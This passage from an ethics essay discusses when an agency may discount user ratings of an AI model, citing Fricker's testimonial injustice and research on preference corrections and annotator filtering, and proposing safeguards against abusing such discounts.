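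The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) explains what can be wrong with this. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a listener believes them less than they deserve. If the reason is prejudice about who the speaker is, Fricker calls it testimonial injustice. Her main example is from Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. Prejudice can also silence people in advance, because nobody asks them. An agency that stopped surveying claimants because "they'd say anything to get their money" would be silencing them in this way.

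An agency can discount a rating for pressure without prejudice if the discount depends on the conditions in which the person spoke, not on who they are. It should give the same person's rating full weight once those conditions are safe, and it should also discount praise from a wealthy applicant whose permit depends on the same office. If it discounts only the ratings of poor or disabled people, it is acting on prejudice, even if it calls them "dependent". Fricker's remedy is for listeners to notice their prejudice and give the speaker more credibility to make up for it. An official who already suspects claimants of exaggerating should correct that suspicion before discounting any rating because the claimant may have been afraid.

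A rating's weight as evidence is also separate from the importance of the person who gave it. A frightened claimant's five stars reveal little about the assistant, which is a reason to put more effort into finding out what the claimant thinks, not to care less about whether the assistant serves them.

The distinction is easy to abuse. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values that such corrections try to recover correspond to anything real, and whether a correction might remove valuable information. They also ask whether someone could use corrections to "intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". The agency might decide that claimants who praise the assistant are sincere, while those who want the office back are merely attached to the past. It could then improve its figures by discounting the second group's feedback, and describe this as a correction for adapted preferences.

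Technical filters can also have large effects. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and the average rating moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The filtering may have improved the data, but it also shows how much power people have over the results when they choose whose answers to exclude.

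Users may also have good reasons for a preference that looks compromised. Noshin and colleagues found that people facing trauma, mental health struggles or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, and argue that removing such replies entirely may be misguided. Developers who discount these users' approval without asking them might remove something that helps them, while accepting all of it might reward an assistant for making them more isolated. Developers can't tell from the ratings alone which mistake is more likely.

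One reply is that operators should change the conditions under which they ask for approval before they reinterpret the answers. This works well for the frightened claimant. If private ratings are as high as the old ones, the agency's suspicion was wrong. If they are much lower, the agency no longer has to guess what claimants meant. Either way, claimants speak for themselves, which avoids much of the danger of paternalism.

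The reply is weaker in other cases. A private form doesn't help with claimants who trust no form, or with a companion-app user who is trying to protect the app from closure. Claimants who have adapted to the loss of the office would need it back first, and reopening it is expensive. Repeated surveys also take time from people who may already be exhausted.

In these cases the operator has to interpret the answers it has, but it can make the discount harder to abuse by setting it before seeing the results, applying it equally to welcome and unwelcome praise, and publishing the original ratings beside the adjusted ones. A claimants' organisation could help choose the discount. The operator should keep complaints in the record unless it has specific evidence that one is false or strategic, since a general theory about dependent people isn't enough to dismiss what one of them reports.

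Discounting approval should also make the operator less certain that users are satisfied, without convincing it that they are dissatisfied. If the agency had to decide next week whether to close another office, frightened claimants' approval would prove neither that others would be happy with the assistant nor that claimants secretly hated it. The agency would have to justify the closure on other grounds, or keep the office open until it had asked properly.
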